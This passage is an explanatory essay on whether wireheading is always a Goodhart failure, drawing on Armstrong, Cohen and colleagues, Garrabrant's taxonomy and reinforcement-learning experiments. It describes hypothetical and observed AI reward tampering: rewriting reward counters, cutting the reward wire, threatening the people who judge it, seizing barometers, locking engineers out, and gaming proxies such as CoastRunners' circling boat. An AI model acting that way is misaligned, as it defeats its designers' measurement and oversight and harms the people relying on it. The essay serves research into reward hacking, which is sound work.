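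*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which the best available policy behaves rather like this employee. An agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns a task reward for succeeding, and the reward is larger if it succeeds sooner. It also has three artificial needs: to explore, to grasp things and to open things. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time, and the agent earns an extra reward for relieving it. In some runs, Metoyer added an action that sets all three needs to zero without the agent exploring, grasping or opening anything.

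The total reward the agent can earn from its needs is limited. The *drive* is the sum of the squares of the three needs, which each start at 0.5, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent earns the amount by which the drive has fallen, or loses the amount by which it has risen. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. The drive can't go below zero, so no sequence of resets can earn more than 0.75.

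Solving the task earns more than that. The shortest solutions took a median of 17 steps, and reaching the goal in 17 steps earns about 0.98 for the task alone. On each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, some route that solved the task earned more than any policy that didn't. When the reset action was available, the best of the routes Metoyer compared used it once or twice and still reached the goal. On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, tampering added only 0.012 or 0.048 to the total, depending on how fast the needs grew.

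An agent following that policy wireheads by the mechanism definition but does everything its designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, wouldn't count this as reward hacking, because its definition requires that optimising the proxy lead to poor performance on the true reward. Armstrong's definition excludes it too, since the agent doesn't manipulate the channel *instead of* pursuing the goal.

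The agents that Metoyer actually trained, using the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, did much worse. Adding the reset action cut the number of training runs that produced an agent that reliably solved the task from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. In a second task, which involved a key, a locked door and a ball, the number fell from 20 of 20 to none.

These agents' choices stayed close to random, unlike those of rats at the lever. An agent picking among its seven actions at random would use the reset on about 14% of steps. In the runs where needs grew slowly, the trained agents used it on only 6% to 10%. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. Metoyer summarizes the result as a failure to learn the task, not simply as learning to tamper.

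This is only partly a Goodhart failure. It is one if the proxy is the satisfaction signal, because the agents collected 93% to 96% of the maximum available from that signal while making little progress on the task it was meant to help with. But their full reward, which combines task and needs, was less than half that of the best routes that solved the task. The agents therefore optimised their full reward badly, whereas the usual concern with Goodhart's law is that an agent will optimise its reward too well. An agent that maximised the full reward here would have solved the task.

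The same experiments also produced some agents that tampered and still did the task. When Metoyer set a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset, all 20 runs ended with an agent that solved the task, and 7 of those agents still used the reset at least once an episode on average. If the designer cares about speed, the result may have been somewhat worse, since episodes in these runs had a median length of 35 steps, compared with 22 when the penalty was 1. But if the goal is to get through the door and reach the target, these seven agents met it. They are the best counterexample to Armstrong's claim under the mechanism definition, because their designer wanted them to complete the task, not just earn a high reward, and they did.

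### A perfect reward function with a hijacked signal

For the last candidate, suppose the designers somehow write a reward function that scores every state of the world correctly. The agent leaves the function alone, but it cuts the wire that carries the function's output and feeds itself a constant reward of 1. If Goodhart's law is about badly chosen objectives, it seems not to apply here, because the objective was perfect.

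The description uses "reward" for two different things. The reward function is a rule that assigns a score to each state of the world, and the reward signal is the number the agent receives. The signal matches the function's score until somebody interferes with the connection between them. In the example below, all values are between 0 and 1.

| What the agent does | Intended goal (V) | Score the function assigns | Signal the agent receives |
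|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cuts the wire | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The function matches V in both rows, and an agent that maximised it would do honest work. The agent that cuts the wire is maximising the signal, which matches V only while the wire is intact. So U here is the signal, and the case is a Goodhart failure. It looks like a counterexample only if "proxy" means just the rule the designers wrote down, without the machinery that transmits its output.

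Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can't learn from experience that its designers care about the function and not the signal. When people send a large reward to tell an agent that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent has to work out what that something is. It may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that".

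A popular account of the argument, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, illustrates it with a magic box that displays how good the world is, from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The function is perfect by assumption, since the box is never wrong. But two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far:

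- its reward is the number on the box;
- its reward is the number that reaches the camera.

The agent can test these hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives 1, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. No experiment can favour that hypothesis over the other, even though it is the one the designers intended, because every reward the agent gets comes through the camera.

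Designers could try to correct this during training by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replies that the agent can revise the second hypothesis to "my reward is what the camera sees, unless someone is pressing the button". The revised hypothesis is slightly more complicated but no less accurate. Cohen thinks that enough corrections of this kind might make it too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he would like people to test this.

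The argument applies only to an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person could, plans rationally when it is uncertain, and can run the test without giving up much. The agent also must not find the designers' hypothesis far more plausible from the start. Cohen says on Hear This Idea that this last condition probably fails for a program that only plays chess. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler theory than one about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chess game, and the program would struggle to test the difference through chess moves.

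For an agent that does meet the conditions, the museum's program is less unusual than it seemed. The museum's engineers want a high number for its own sake, while designers with a magic box want a better world. As long as the reward channel is intact, an agent in training could receive the same rewards from either group, so it can't use them to work out which group it is working for. If it later takes control of the signal, it may have made no mistake by any standard available to it. The designers with the box still have a Goodhart failure, because they relied on the signal as a proxy for a better world. Similarly, the employee who clipped the pedometer to a dog wanted the bonus all along, but the employer was still using the step count as a proxy for health.

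### Which definitions make the claim true?

Armstrong's claim holds under definitions where someone must have been seeking a high reading and the reading must have come at the expense of what it was supposed to measure.

The mechanism definition has the first but not the second, so the claim is false under that definition. The museum's program and the pure hedonist both raise their reward directly without disappointing anyone. Requiring the reward to stand for something other than itself would exclude these two cases, but Metoyer's seven agents would still be counterexamples, because their rewards did stand for something else and they achieved it.

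AISafety.info's picture of the counter requires that the agent's goals have not been achieved, but it allows anything to have raised the counter. Under that definition, a short circuit that raises the counter is enough to disprove the claim that every case of wireheading is a Goodhart failure.

Every case of wireheading is a Goodhart failure under Armstrong's definition, provided it includes the condition that the agent was seeking a high reading, and under the similar definition in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* An agent that tampers and then does the task as well as its score indicates is not a wirehead under either definition, however it got its reward.

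## Is every Goodhart failure a case of wireheading?

Not every Goodhart failure is a case of wireheading. The employee who walked on a bad knee until it needed surgery made the step count unreliable as a guide to health, but the pedometer counted every step correctly and nobody interfered with it. Some definitions of wireheading are broad enough to include almost every such failure. Armstrong's definition is meant to exclude them, but it relies on the word "narrow", which is hard to define precisely.

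### A definition that covers almost everything

The 2012 definition comes closest to making every Goodhart failure a case of wireheading. It counts an agent as wireheaded if the agent systematically exploits a gap between its true utility and a substitute. True utility is how well the agent's real goals are met in the real world, and the agent calculates the substitute from its own model of the world.

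The definition assumes that computing power is scarce, so any real agent replaces its true goals with something easier to compute. The two will differ somewhere, and an agent that habitually exploits the difference is collecting counterfeit utility. The article that proposed the definition raises the possibility that confirmation bias and self-serving beliefs are weak forms of wireheading, since they make people feel better by distorting their picture of the world.

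Armstrong objected in *Defining AI wireheading* that this definition is nearly as general as calling every Goodhart failure wireheading. It even seems to cover the earlier agent that kept picking bad options because its estimates of them were noisy, though hardly anyone would call merely misjudging some options wireheading.

Restricting "true utility" to the agent's own goals would make the definition too narrow. An AI that wants only a high number in its reward counter, like the museum's program, achieves its own goal when it overwrites the counter, so the definition would exclude the clearest example of wireheading in a machine. To include it, the definition would have to take "true utility" to mean what the designers wanted, and then almost any badly specified goal would count as wireheading.

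### The air-pressure AI

Armstrong lists several ways for his weather-controlling AI to get its reward for raising air pressure, which start inside the machine and move outwards:

- It rewrites its reward counter, or alters the wire that feeds the counter.
- It threatens the people who decide what to put on the wire.
- It takes control of all the world's barometers and sets them to show high pressure.
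- It builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air.
- It fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

He thinks all of these are clearly wireheading except the last.

When the AI tampers with the counter or the wire, it changes the number without changing what the number measures. The people it threatens are also part of the measurement channel, because their verdict is supposed to depend on the air but now depends on the threat. The barometers are part of the channel too, further from the number.

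The domes are odder because the barometers inside them correctly measure the pressure of the air around them. The mistake is using those readings to judge the pressure of the whole atmosphere. So an AI can wirehead without making any instrument give a false reading.

Adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere really does raise the pressure. Surface pressure comes from the weight of the air above, so adding a tenth to the mass of the atmosphere raises it by roughly a tenth, and every barometer on Earth would correctly show the increase. If the added gas is all carbon dioxide, about 6% of the molecules in the air will be carbon dioxide, which is dangerous to breathe. This is a severe Goodhart failure because Armstrong supposes that people wanted higher pressure so that they could enjoy better weather, and they couldn't enjoy it in that air.

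The case of the AI that releases carbon dioxide also comes surprisingly close to fitting his definition of wireheading, in which an agent manipulates a narrow measurement channel that then stops measuring the goal. If we treat air pressure itself as a measure of good weather, the AI has manipulated the pressure instead of improving the weather, and high pressure no longer indicates good weather. The definition excludes this case because the channel must be narrow. The counter, the wire, the people's statements, the barometers and the pockets of air around them are all tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas releasing carbon dioxide changes the world on the same scale as the AI's intended goal.

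Some Goodhart failures don't involve a measuring device. A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* imagined an AI that was trained to raise air pressure but learned a different goal, protecting the Earth from cosmic radiation. The two goals could look the same in training because a thicker atmosphere blocks more radiation. A more capable version of this AI might surround the Earth with an iron shell, and the commenter noted that it could do this with or without radiation sensors.

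### Drilled pupils and a circling boat

Armstrong's next example of a Goodhart failure without wireheading is teaching to the test. A school that wants high results drills its pupils in the skills the test covers and has them memorise certain facts. The results then become a worse measure of how well educated the pupils are. But teachers use drilling, training and memorisation anyway, so Armstrong says the school hasn't gained control of a narrow measurement channel, except in extreme cases.

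The verdict seems right, but narrowness can't be the reason for it, because a two-hour exam is a very narrow channel compared with an education. The school's drilling isn't wireheading because it changed the pupils, and the exam then measured what they could do. If the head teacher had corrected the answer sheets after the pupils went home, that would have been manipulating the channel. Armstrong therefore needs the word "narrow" to exclude the carbon dioxide case and "manipulates" to exclude the drilling.

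His hardest example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes how researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for getting round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark.

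The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a problem with *shaping rewards*, which are small rewards for steps toward finishing a task. They make some tasks easier to learn, but they can also change which strategy is best. One way to avoid this is to assign every position a fixed number, called its potential, and reward the agent by the change in potential when it moves. The targets in the lagoon gave the boat a reward on every lap. With potentials, a lap that ended where it started would give no net shaping reward, ignoring any discount for later rewards, because the gains and losses would cancel.

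Armstrong says that the boat is certainly a Goodhart failure but probably not wireheading. The game's world isn't very rich, and the agent is supposed to hit targets, so it has just found an unusual way of doing its task. He then imagines the same behaviour in a small part of a much richer game such as SimCity, where players build a city while balancing taxes, population and amenities. The score there is meant to reflect all of this, so he thinks getting a high score by going round in circles would be much closer to wireheading.

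This seems inconsistent with his treatment of the school. The agent doesn't touch the score counter in either game. It earns its points by the rules, just as the drilled pupils earn their marks by answering the questions. If that means the school isn't wireheading, the agent shouldn't count as wireheading in either game, and both cases would be reward gaming, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward process without changing the process. SimCity differs only in how much the designers wanted the score to cover. Armstrong offers the comparison to show how much judgement these cases can require, and it does. It also suggests that he uses "narrow" both for the thing the agent interferes with and for how little of the goal the agent's activity serves.

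### The growing domes

A small dome around each barometer is wireheading, but Armstrong says that a single dome around the whole planet, with extra air pumped in, would not be. If the small domes grew until they merged, the AI would stop wireheading at some point, but no particular metre of growth would make the difference. Armstrong concludes that ambiguous cases must exist, having said at the start that no definition would be perfectly sharp.

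The change is gradual. Suppose 10,000 barometers are spaced so that their domes don't overlap, and the AI spreads its extra air evenly under the domes. If the domes cover a fifth of the Earth's surface, the barometers will show five times the average rise in pressure over the whole planet. In general, they exaggerate the average rise by a factor of one divided by the share of the surface covered.

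| Width of each dome | Share of the Earth covered | Rise on the barometers, compared with the true average rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | almost none | about 16 billion times |
| 100 kilometres | 15% | about 6.5 times |
| 200 kilometres | 62% | about 1.6 times |
| One dome over everything | 100% | equal |

A commenter replied that the growing domes don't create a paradox, because no reasonably simple objective lies between one that leads to small domes and one that leads to a single large dome. A small change in an objective can completely change the best plan for achieving it.

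In the example, the supply of air is fixed. An AI whose objective is high barometer readings will build the smallest domes it can, since they give the highest readings. An AI whose objective is high average pressure has no reason to prefer any width, because the average is the same for all of them. If the objective puts 90% of the weight on the average and 10% on the readings, the AI will still build the smallest domes, because only the readings depend on the width. No mixture of these two objectives makes medium-sized domes the best choice.

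Other simple objectives do, though. An AI whose objective is to raise the air pressure wherever people live would build domes the size of towns. Those domes would be a success if the designers cared only about the air people breathe. But suppose the designers cared about the whole atmosphere and used barometers in towns to measure it. The AI would then have raised the pressure around the instruments and in a lot of other air too, and it is hard to say whether that is wireheading.

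The reply also assumes that the agent finds the best plan for its objective, and many agents don't. The agents Metoyer trained did far worse than the best available policy, so what an ideal planner would build is weak evidence of what a trained system will do. Even if medium-sized domes never appeared, that would only make the unclear cases rare, and we would still have to decide what to call them.

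### Can "narrow" be made precise?

Defining "narrow" by physical size works for barometers but not for exams or scores, because they have no size that we could usefully compare with an education or a city.

Another way is to ask how much of the goal the measure covers. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe work quality as having several dimensions, only some of which the evaluation measures. They prove that an agent whose behaviour depends partly on the evaluation will put too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions.

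Suppose a teacher divides the school year between tested and untested subjects, which matter equally. The benefit of each grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so the first hours help most. A teacher who ignored the test would split the year evenly. Now suppose the teacher gives half the weight to total benefit and half to test results, which measure the benefit of the tested subjects accurately. The tested subjects then have a weight of 1 and the untested ones a weight of 0.5. To maximise this weighted total, the teacher divides the time in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the tested subjects get 80% of the year and the total benefit falls by about 5%.

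That is a mild Goodhart failure, and nobody has cheated. Incomplete coverage causes ordinary failures too, so it can't be what makes something wireheading.

Wang and Huang also draw a distinction that looks more promising. In the *Goodhart regime*, the agent only shifts its effort around within a fixed evaluation system. In the *Campbell regime*, it also spends some of its resources making the evaluation worse. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that an agent will switch from the first regime to the second once it is capable enough.

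The Campbell regime, as they define it, is not quite wireheading. It covers agents that produce work that is harder to assess, but excludes those that modify the evaluator's code, such as the AI that rewrites its own counter. But the idea is easy to extend to any action that makes the evaluation work less well, and the extended version sorts most of Armstrong's cases without referring to size. Rewriting the counter, threatening people, seizing barometers and building domes all damage the evaluation, while drilling pupils and circling the lagoon don't change how well it works. The SimCity agent would not count as wireheading either, though Armstrong leans towards saying it does.

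The carbon dioxide case shows the limit of this approach. The barometers still report air pressure, but the AI has ruined them if they were meant to tell people whether the weather is getting better. We can't decide whether the agent damaged a channel until we specify what the channel was supposed to report. The growing domes also remain a matter of degree, although the last column of the table quantifies it. A clearer term can replace "narrow", but applying it still requires a judgement about what people were relying on the measure for.

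### Failures where the agent can't touch its reward

None of this uncertainty affects the answer to the main question, because there are plenty of Goodhart failures in which the agent had no way to interfere with a measurement. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for them systematically. (Their introduction illustrates Goodhart's law with students who cheat in exams, which is closer to wireheading than anything in their experiments.)

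They used four kinds of small simulated world: plain grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, worlds with random connections between up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each world, they drew two reward functions at random, set some of the values to zero, and used one function as the true reward. They then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from very like the true reward to quite unlike it.

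Karwowski and colleagues had the agent plan using one of the proxies and varied how hard it optimised, from almost random behaviour to the best possible plan for that proxy. At each level, they calculated how much true reward the plan would earn. The proxy was a fixed table of numbers. The agent could move between states, but it had no sensor to fool, counter to rewrite or judge to threaten.

In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. We can infer little from this about how often real projects fail, since designers don't choose rewards at random and the count includes very small drops. The count also leaves out cases in which the true reward levelled off while the proxy kept rising, which would still be Goodhart failures in the broad sense. The drops tended to be larger when the proxy was less like the true reward, and smaller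 when the agent was short-sighted. The number of states made no clear difference.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in a space, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

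In a two-dimensional version, an agent starts in the middle of a walled field. The proxy rewards moving north, and the true reward is for moving 60 degrees east of north. If the agent follows the proxy, it walks due north. Each metre earns 1 unit of proxy reward and 0.5 units of true reward, so after ten metres it has 10 units of proxy reward and 5 of true reward.

Then the agent reaches a wall that runs roughly north-west and follows it, because that still takes it further north. Each metre along the wall earns 0.6 units of proxy reward but loses about 0.39 units of true reward, because it also takes the agent west. After another ten metres, the proxy total is 16 and the true total has dropped to about 1.

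The walls represent limits on what an agent can do, such as not being able to spend the same time in two states. Hitting a wall doesn't always lower the true reward. If this one had run north-east, following it would have increased both rewards. But as the agent keeps optimising, each new wall turns it further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of losing true reward grows.

Designers can use the same picture to decide when to stop. If they know that the proxy is at most 60 degrees away from the true reward, they can stop once each metre adds less than the sine of 60 degrees, or about 0.87 units of proxy reward. In the field, the agent would stop at the wall and keep its 5 units. But it would also stop at a wall running north-east, where it could safely have gone on. In the experiments, this rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending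 on the type of world.

### Traffic, legal answers and recommendations

Later work has found the same pattern in more realistic settings. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator to raise the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps couldn't move at all. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, was about 25 times worse than under a standard model of human driving.

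The cars were going faster on average, and the simulator measured their speed correctly. Yet this counts as reward hacking under the same definition as Laidlaw and colleagues' robot in the sprinkler, which made dry tomatoes appear watered. That definition compares only how much true reward the agent earned, so it can't be used to distinguish causing a traffic jam from deceiving a sensor.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a failure in a language model trained for legal reasoning. The proxy rewarded surface features of the model's answers, and all of these features moved in the intended direction, but the answers did not improve. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

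Failures like these could be far worse than a traffic jam. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves in a formal model that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A suitable proxy with less information can still improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. An AI with no access to its reward counter could therefore still be extremely dangerous.

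Some systems fall between the boat and the barometers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions change what the user likes, and found that optimizing the measure further could do harm. Suppose such a system learns from clicks. If its designers wanted to serve the tastes people arrived with, the system has influenced the people whose clicks were supposed to reveal those tastes, much as the air-pressure AI influenced its judges. If the designers only wanted people to get what they like now, the clicks are still an accurate measure of people's tastes, but the system has changed those tastes.

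## Which kind of Goodhart failure is wireheading?

Wireheading fits best under *metric manipulation*, in which someone sets a measure directly instead of changing what it is supposed to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as a form of causal Goodhart, one of their four mechanisms. But in their basic model, the goal belongs to whoever manipulates the measure. An AI that takes over its reward counter is a separate agent from the people whose goal it fails, so this case also involves adversarial Goodhart.

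### The four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), using examples from basketball. Suppose a scout wants skilled players (V) and chooses them by height (U).

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, U = V + X, so options with a high U tend to have a high V but also a high X. The optimizer's curse is an example of this. Height helps in basketball, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse. A scout who knows only the candidates' heights should still take the tallest. For that reason, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant, argues that this isn't really Goodhart's law, because height was an imperfect guide before anyone selected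 for it and hasn't become a worse one.

In *extremal* Goodhart, a very high U takes the agent into conditions where the usual relationship between U and V doesn't hold. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons this can happen. First, people may have fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases, and the rule was never accurate far from them. Second, the relationship itself may change at some point a, so that V = U + x below a and V = U + y above it. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low once the wind is stronger than it can handle.

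In *causal* Goodhart, U and V are correlated, but someone raises U by some means other than raising V. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and starts practising basketball. His test for this mechanism is whether the problem goes away when you pick from existing cases instead of intervening. For example, picking a good basketball player is a sensible way to find a tall person.

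In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with a different goal W knows that the scout relies on U and makes high values of U coincide with W. For example, players who want a contract may lie about their height.

A player who lies about his height is also manipulating a metric, so the four mechanisms can overlap.

### Where the agent intervenes

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms of causal Goodhart by which variable someone sets:

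- In *shared cause intervention*, U and V both depend on some X, and someone sets X. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills may raise their scores on two different tests, but each score then becomes a worse guide to the other.
- In *intermediary intervention*, V affects X and X affects U. Someone sets X, so U no longer depends on V.
- In metric manipulation, someone sets U itself, like a teacher who changes the marks.

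Armstrong's weather-controlling AI, which gets its reward for raising air pressure, shows the last two forms. It manipulates the metric when it rewrites its reward counter, and it intervenes on an intermediary when it builds a small dome around each barometer, because the air next to the barometer comes between the atmosphere and the reading. It also intervenes on an intermediary when it threatens the judges. The difference matters little here, since it depends on whether we take U to be the reading or the number in the counter. Either way, the AI has replaced V's influence on U with its own choice.

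The school that teaches to the test is closer to shared cause intervention, because drilling changes the pupils and not the marking. The causal model therefore explains why Armstrong counts the domes as wireheading but not the drilling, without our having to decide whether an exam is a "narrow" channel.

Metric manipulation is a worse fit for the AI that fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the agent sets U without affecting anything else in the model. The carbon dioxide also makes the air dangerous to breathe, so strictly this case doesn't qualify. But an AI that locks its engineers out of the building to protect its counter is surely wireheading, and it may do great damage to V, in which case the strict definition excludes it too. We could relax the definition to require only that the agent's effect on U doesn't work through V. The lockout would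 then count, but so would the carbon dioxide if V is good weather, because the AI raises the pressure without improving the weather.

### Whose goal is it?

Manheim and Garrabrant use *regulator* to mean someone who has a goal but can't act on it directly, so they act on a metric instead. In the three forms above, the regulator's own intervention spoils the metric.

People sometimes do this with no second agent involved. Garrabrant's tentative example is someone who avoids the doctor because not hearing about any illness is a proxy for being healthy. This person wants to be healthy and relies on the doctor to find out whether they are, but has cut off that information.

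A wireheading AI is different because V belongs to somebody else. Manheim and Garrabrant note that, in their example of the teacher who changes marks, they assume the teacher is the regulator. They classify the case as adversarial Goodhart if the teacher works for someone else who relies on the marks.

One type of adversarial Goodhart is the *cobra effect*, which takes its name from a story that may not be true. British officials in colonial India are supposed to have paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. In the formal version, the regulator's incentive adds the metric to whatever the agent already wanted:

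new goal = old goal + U.

The agent then changes a cause of U that the regulator hadn't noticed or had assumed was constant. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as causal Goodhart through metric manipulation. A reinforcement learner that pursues only reward is the limiting case, because it has no old goal and its new goal is just U.

Wireheading by an AI is both causal, which describes how the measure stops working, and adversarial, which describes whose interests the agent was serving. "Adversarial" on its own is too broad, because it also covers agents that exploit a measure without tampering with it. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier post by Garrabrant, gives the example of a programmer whose employer rewards him for lines of code. He writes a script that produces useless lines and spends the day slacking off, but the employer's count of the lines is still correct.

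*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also calls the adversarial category too broad. It suggests defining wireheading more narrowly, as adversarial Goodhart in which the agent has so much influence over the reporting that deceiving the principal (the person it works for) is easier than achieving the goal. The post then raises the question of whether this differs from what happened at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, where executives got bonuses for reporting higher earnings. They inflated the earnings statements and made decisions that raised short-term earnings at the expense of long-term profits.

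The same incentive produced two different failures. Inflating the statements corrupted the report, so it fits the proposed definition. The short-term decisions brought in real earnings, which the company could report correctly, but those earnings poorly predicted its future. The word "easier" is a weakness in the definition, because an agent may tamper even when tampering is harder than honest work, if it yields more reward.

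Another problem with treating wireheading as causal Goodhart is that Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding". The person who takes up basketball to grow taller makes that mistake, but an AI that takes over its reward counter may understand cause and effect. If anyone misunderstood, the designers did, because they expected the AI to raise U by raising V. Manheim also expects such mistakes to appear in full deployment rather than in limited tests, since testers usually choose a world whose causes they understand.

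### One tampering plan among a thousand

Wireheading doesn't have to be extremal Goodhart. An agent that controls its counter can set it very high, but it can also produce an ordinary reading. If an employee clips a pedometer to a dog that walks 9,000 steps a day, the count looks ordinary but gives the employer no information about the employee's health.

The extremal description is more useful if we consider how the agent chooses its plan. Suppose an agent has 1,000 honest plans. Each has a true value V and an error X, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and U = V + X. Another plan tampers with the measurement and has U = 10 and V = 0. The agent looks at a random sample of the 1,001 plans and picks the one with the highest U.

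| Plans the agent looks at | Chance that they include the tampering plan | Expected V of its choice | Expected V if all the plans were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 500 | 50% | 1.07 | 2.15 |
| All | 100% | 0 | 2.29 |

The row for 100 plans shows how these numbers are calculated. The standard deviation of U among honest plans is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a U of about 3.55. V and X contribute equally on average, so the expected V of the best honest plan is half of that, or 1.77. But there is a 10% chance that the agent has seen the tampering plan. If it has, it will almost certainly pick that plan, because an honest plan would need a U more than seven standard deviations above average to beat it. The overall expected V is therefore 0.9 ×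 1.77, or about 1.60.

When no plan involves tampering, noise makes U exaggerate V by a factor of two, but considering more plans still increases the expected V. When the list includes the tampering plan, the expected V peaks at about 120 plans, then falls to zero as the agent considers more.

The usual remedies for noise don't stop the agent from picking the tampering plan. An agent that knows how noisy U is can halve every score, which correctly predicts the V of the best honest plan. But halving also gives the tampering plan a predicted V of 5, so the agent still picks it. A more accurate measure doesn't help either. Reducing the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 0.1 raises the expected V of the best of the 1,000 honest plans from about 2.3 to about 3.2, but an agent that looks at all 1,001 plans still ends up with a V of 0. Wang and Huang make the related point that people can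 get better outcomes by improving the evaluation in their Goodhart regime, where the agent can't affect it.

A designer would also find it hard to detect the problem from the overall statistics. The correlation between U and V is about 0.71 over the honest plans and 0.69 over all 1,001. Garrabrant's earlier post has a more extreme example, in which U runs from 0 to 1,000 and V equals U except at 1,000, where V is 0. The correlation is above 0.99, but maximising U gives the worst possible V.

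In this example, a U of 10 is so unusual that a suspicious designer could reject it. But a plan that tampers with the measurement could set U to 5 instead. It would still beat all 1,000 honest plans about four times in five, and a 5 wouldn't look very strange, because the best honest plan scores above 5 the rest of the time.

The same failure can be extremal or causal, depending on which step we look at. The agent's search is extremal Goodhart, because it ends at an unusual plan where U no longer indicates V. Carrying out the plan is causal Goodhart, because it sets U without going through V. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem goes away when we pick from existing cases instead of intervening. It does if the cases are days of ordinary weather, but not if they are plans, because some of the plans may themselves be interventions.

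### Heavy-tailed errors

The tampering plan has an error of 10, while the other errors have a standard deviation of 1. Errors this extreme can also occur without tampering if their distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Much of the mathematical work on Goodhart's law is about such errors, so it might also explain wireheading.

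Kwa and colleagues show why heavy tails can make the usual penalty for straying from the original language model fail. The penalty uses *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose an answer from the original model has a 1/t³ chance of earning a reward above t, for any t of at least 1. The chance of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a billion.

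If the model is changed to give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before, its average reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward rises by about the same amount, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. If the rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112. With heavy tails, then, a model can get a huge average reward while almost all of its answers, and their true value, stay the same. Kwa and colleagues point out that this is only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training won't necessarily find it.

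They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 answers from a language model, and also used an optimisation method to search for text with an unusually high reward. The best text they found was so unlikely that a model which produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a divergence of more than 13. This is good evidence against extreme errors of the kinds they searched for. But the tests provide little evidence about tampering, because none of the text they scored could change the reward model or its output. Random sampling can also miss rare cases. If one string in a million triggered an enormous reward, a sample of 30,000 would miss it about 97% of the time.

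Exponentially distributed errors are an intermediate case between errors that fall off very quickly and those with heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider such errors with a goal V spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the average error is 0.2, selecting for a higher U raises the expected V to about 0.81 and then has no further effect.

Two papers from 2026 study how the tails of a reward model's errors affect *best-of-N* selection, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. One of them, *Whether or Where?*, proves that when the errors follow a bell curve and the true quality varies continuously up to some maximum, the gap between the chosen answer's quality and that maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N). To halve the gap, you have to raise N to the fourth power, for example from a thousand answers to a trillion. The paper also proves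 that if the errors are heavy-tailed, the expected quality of the chosen answer eventually falls back towards that of an average answer as N grows.

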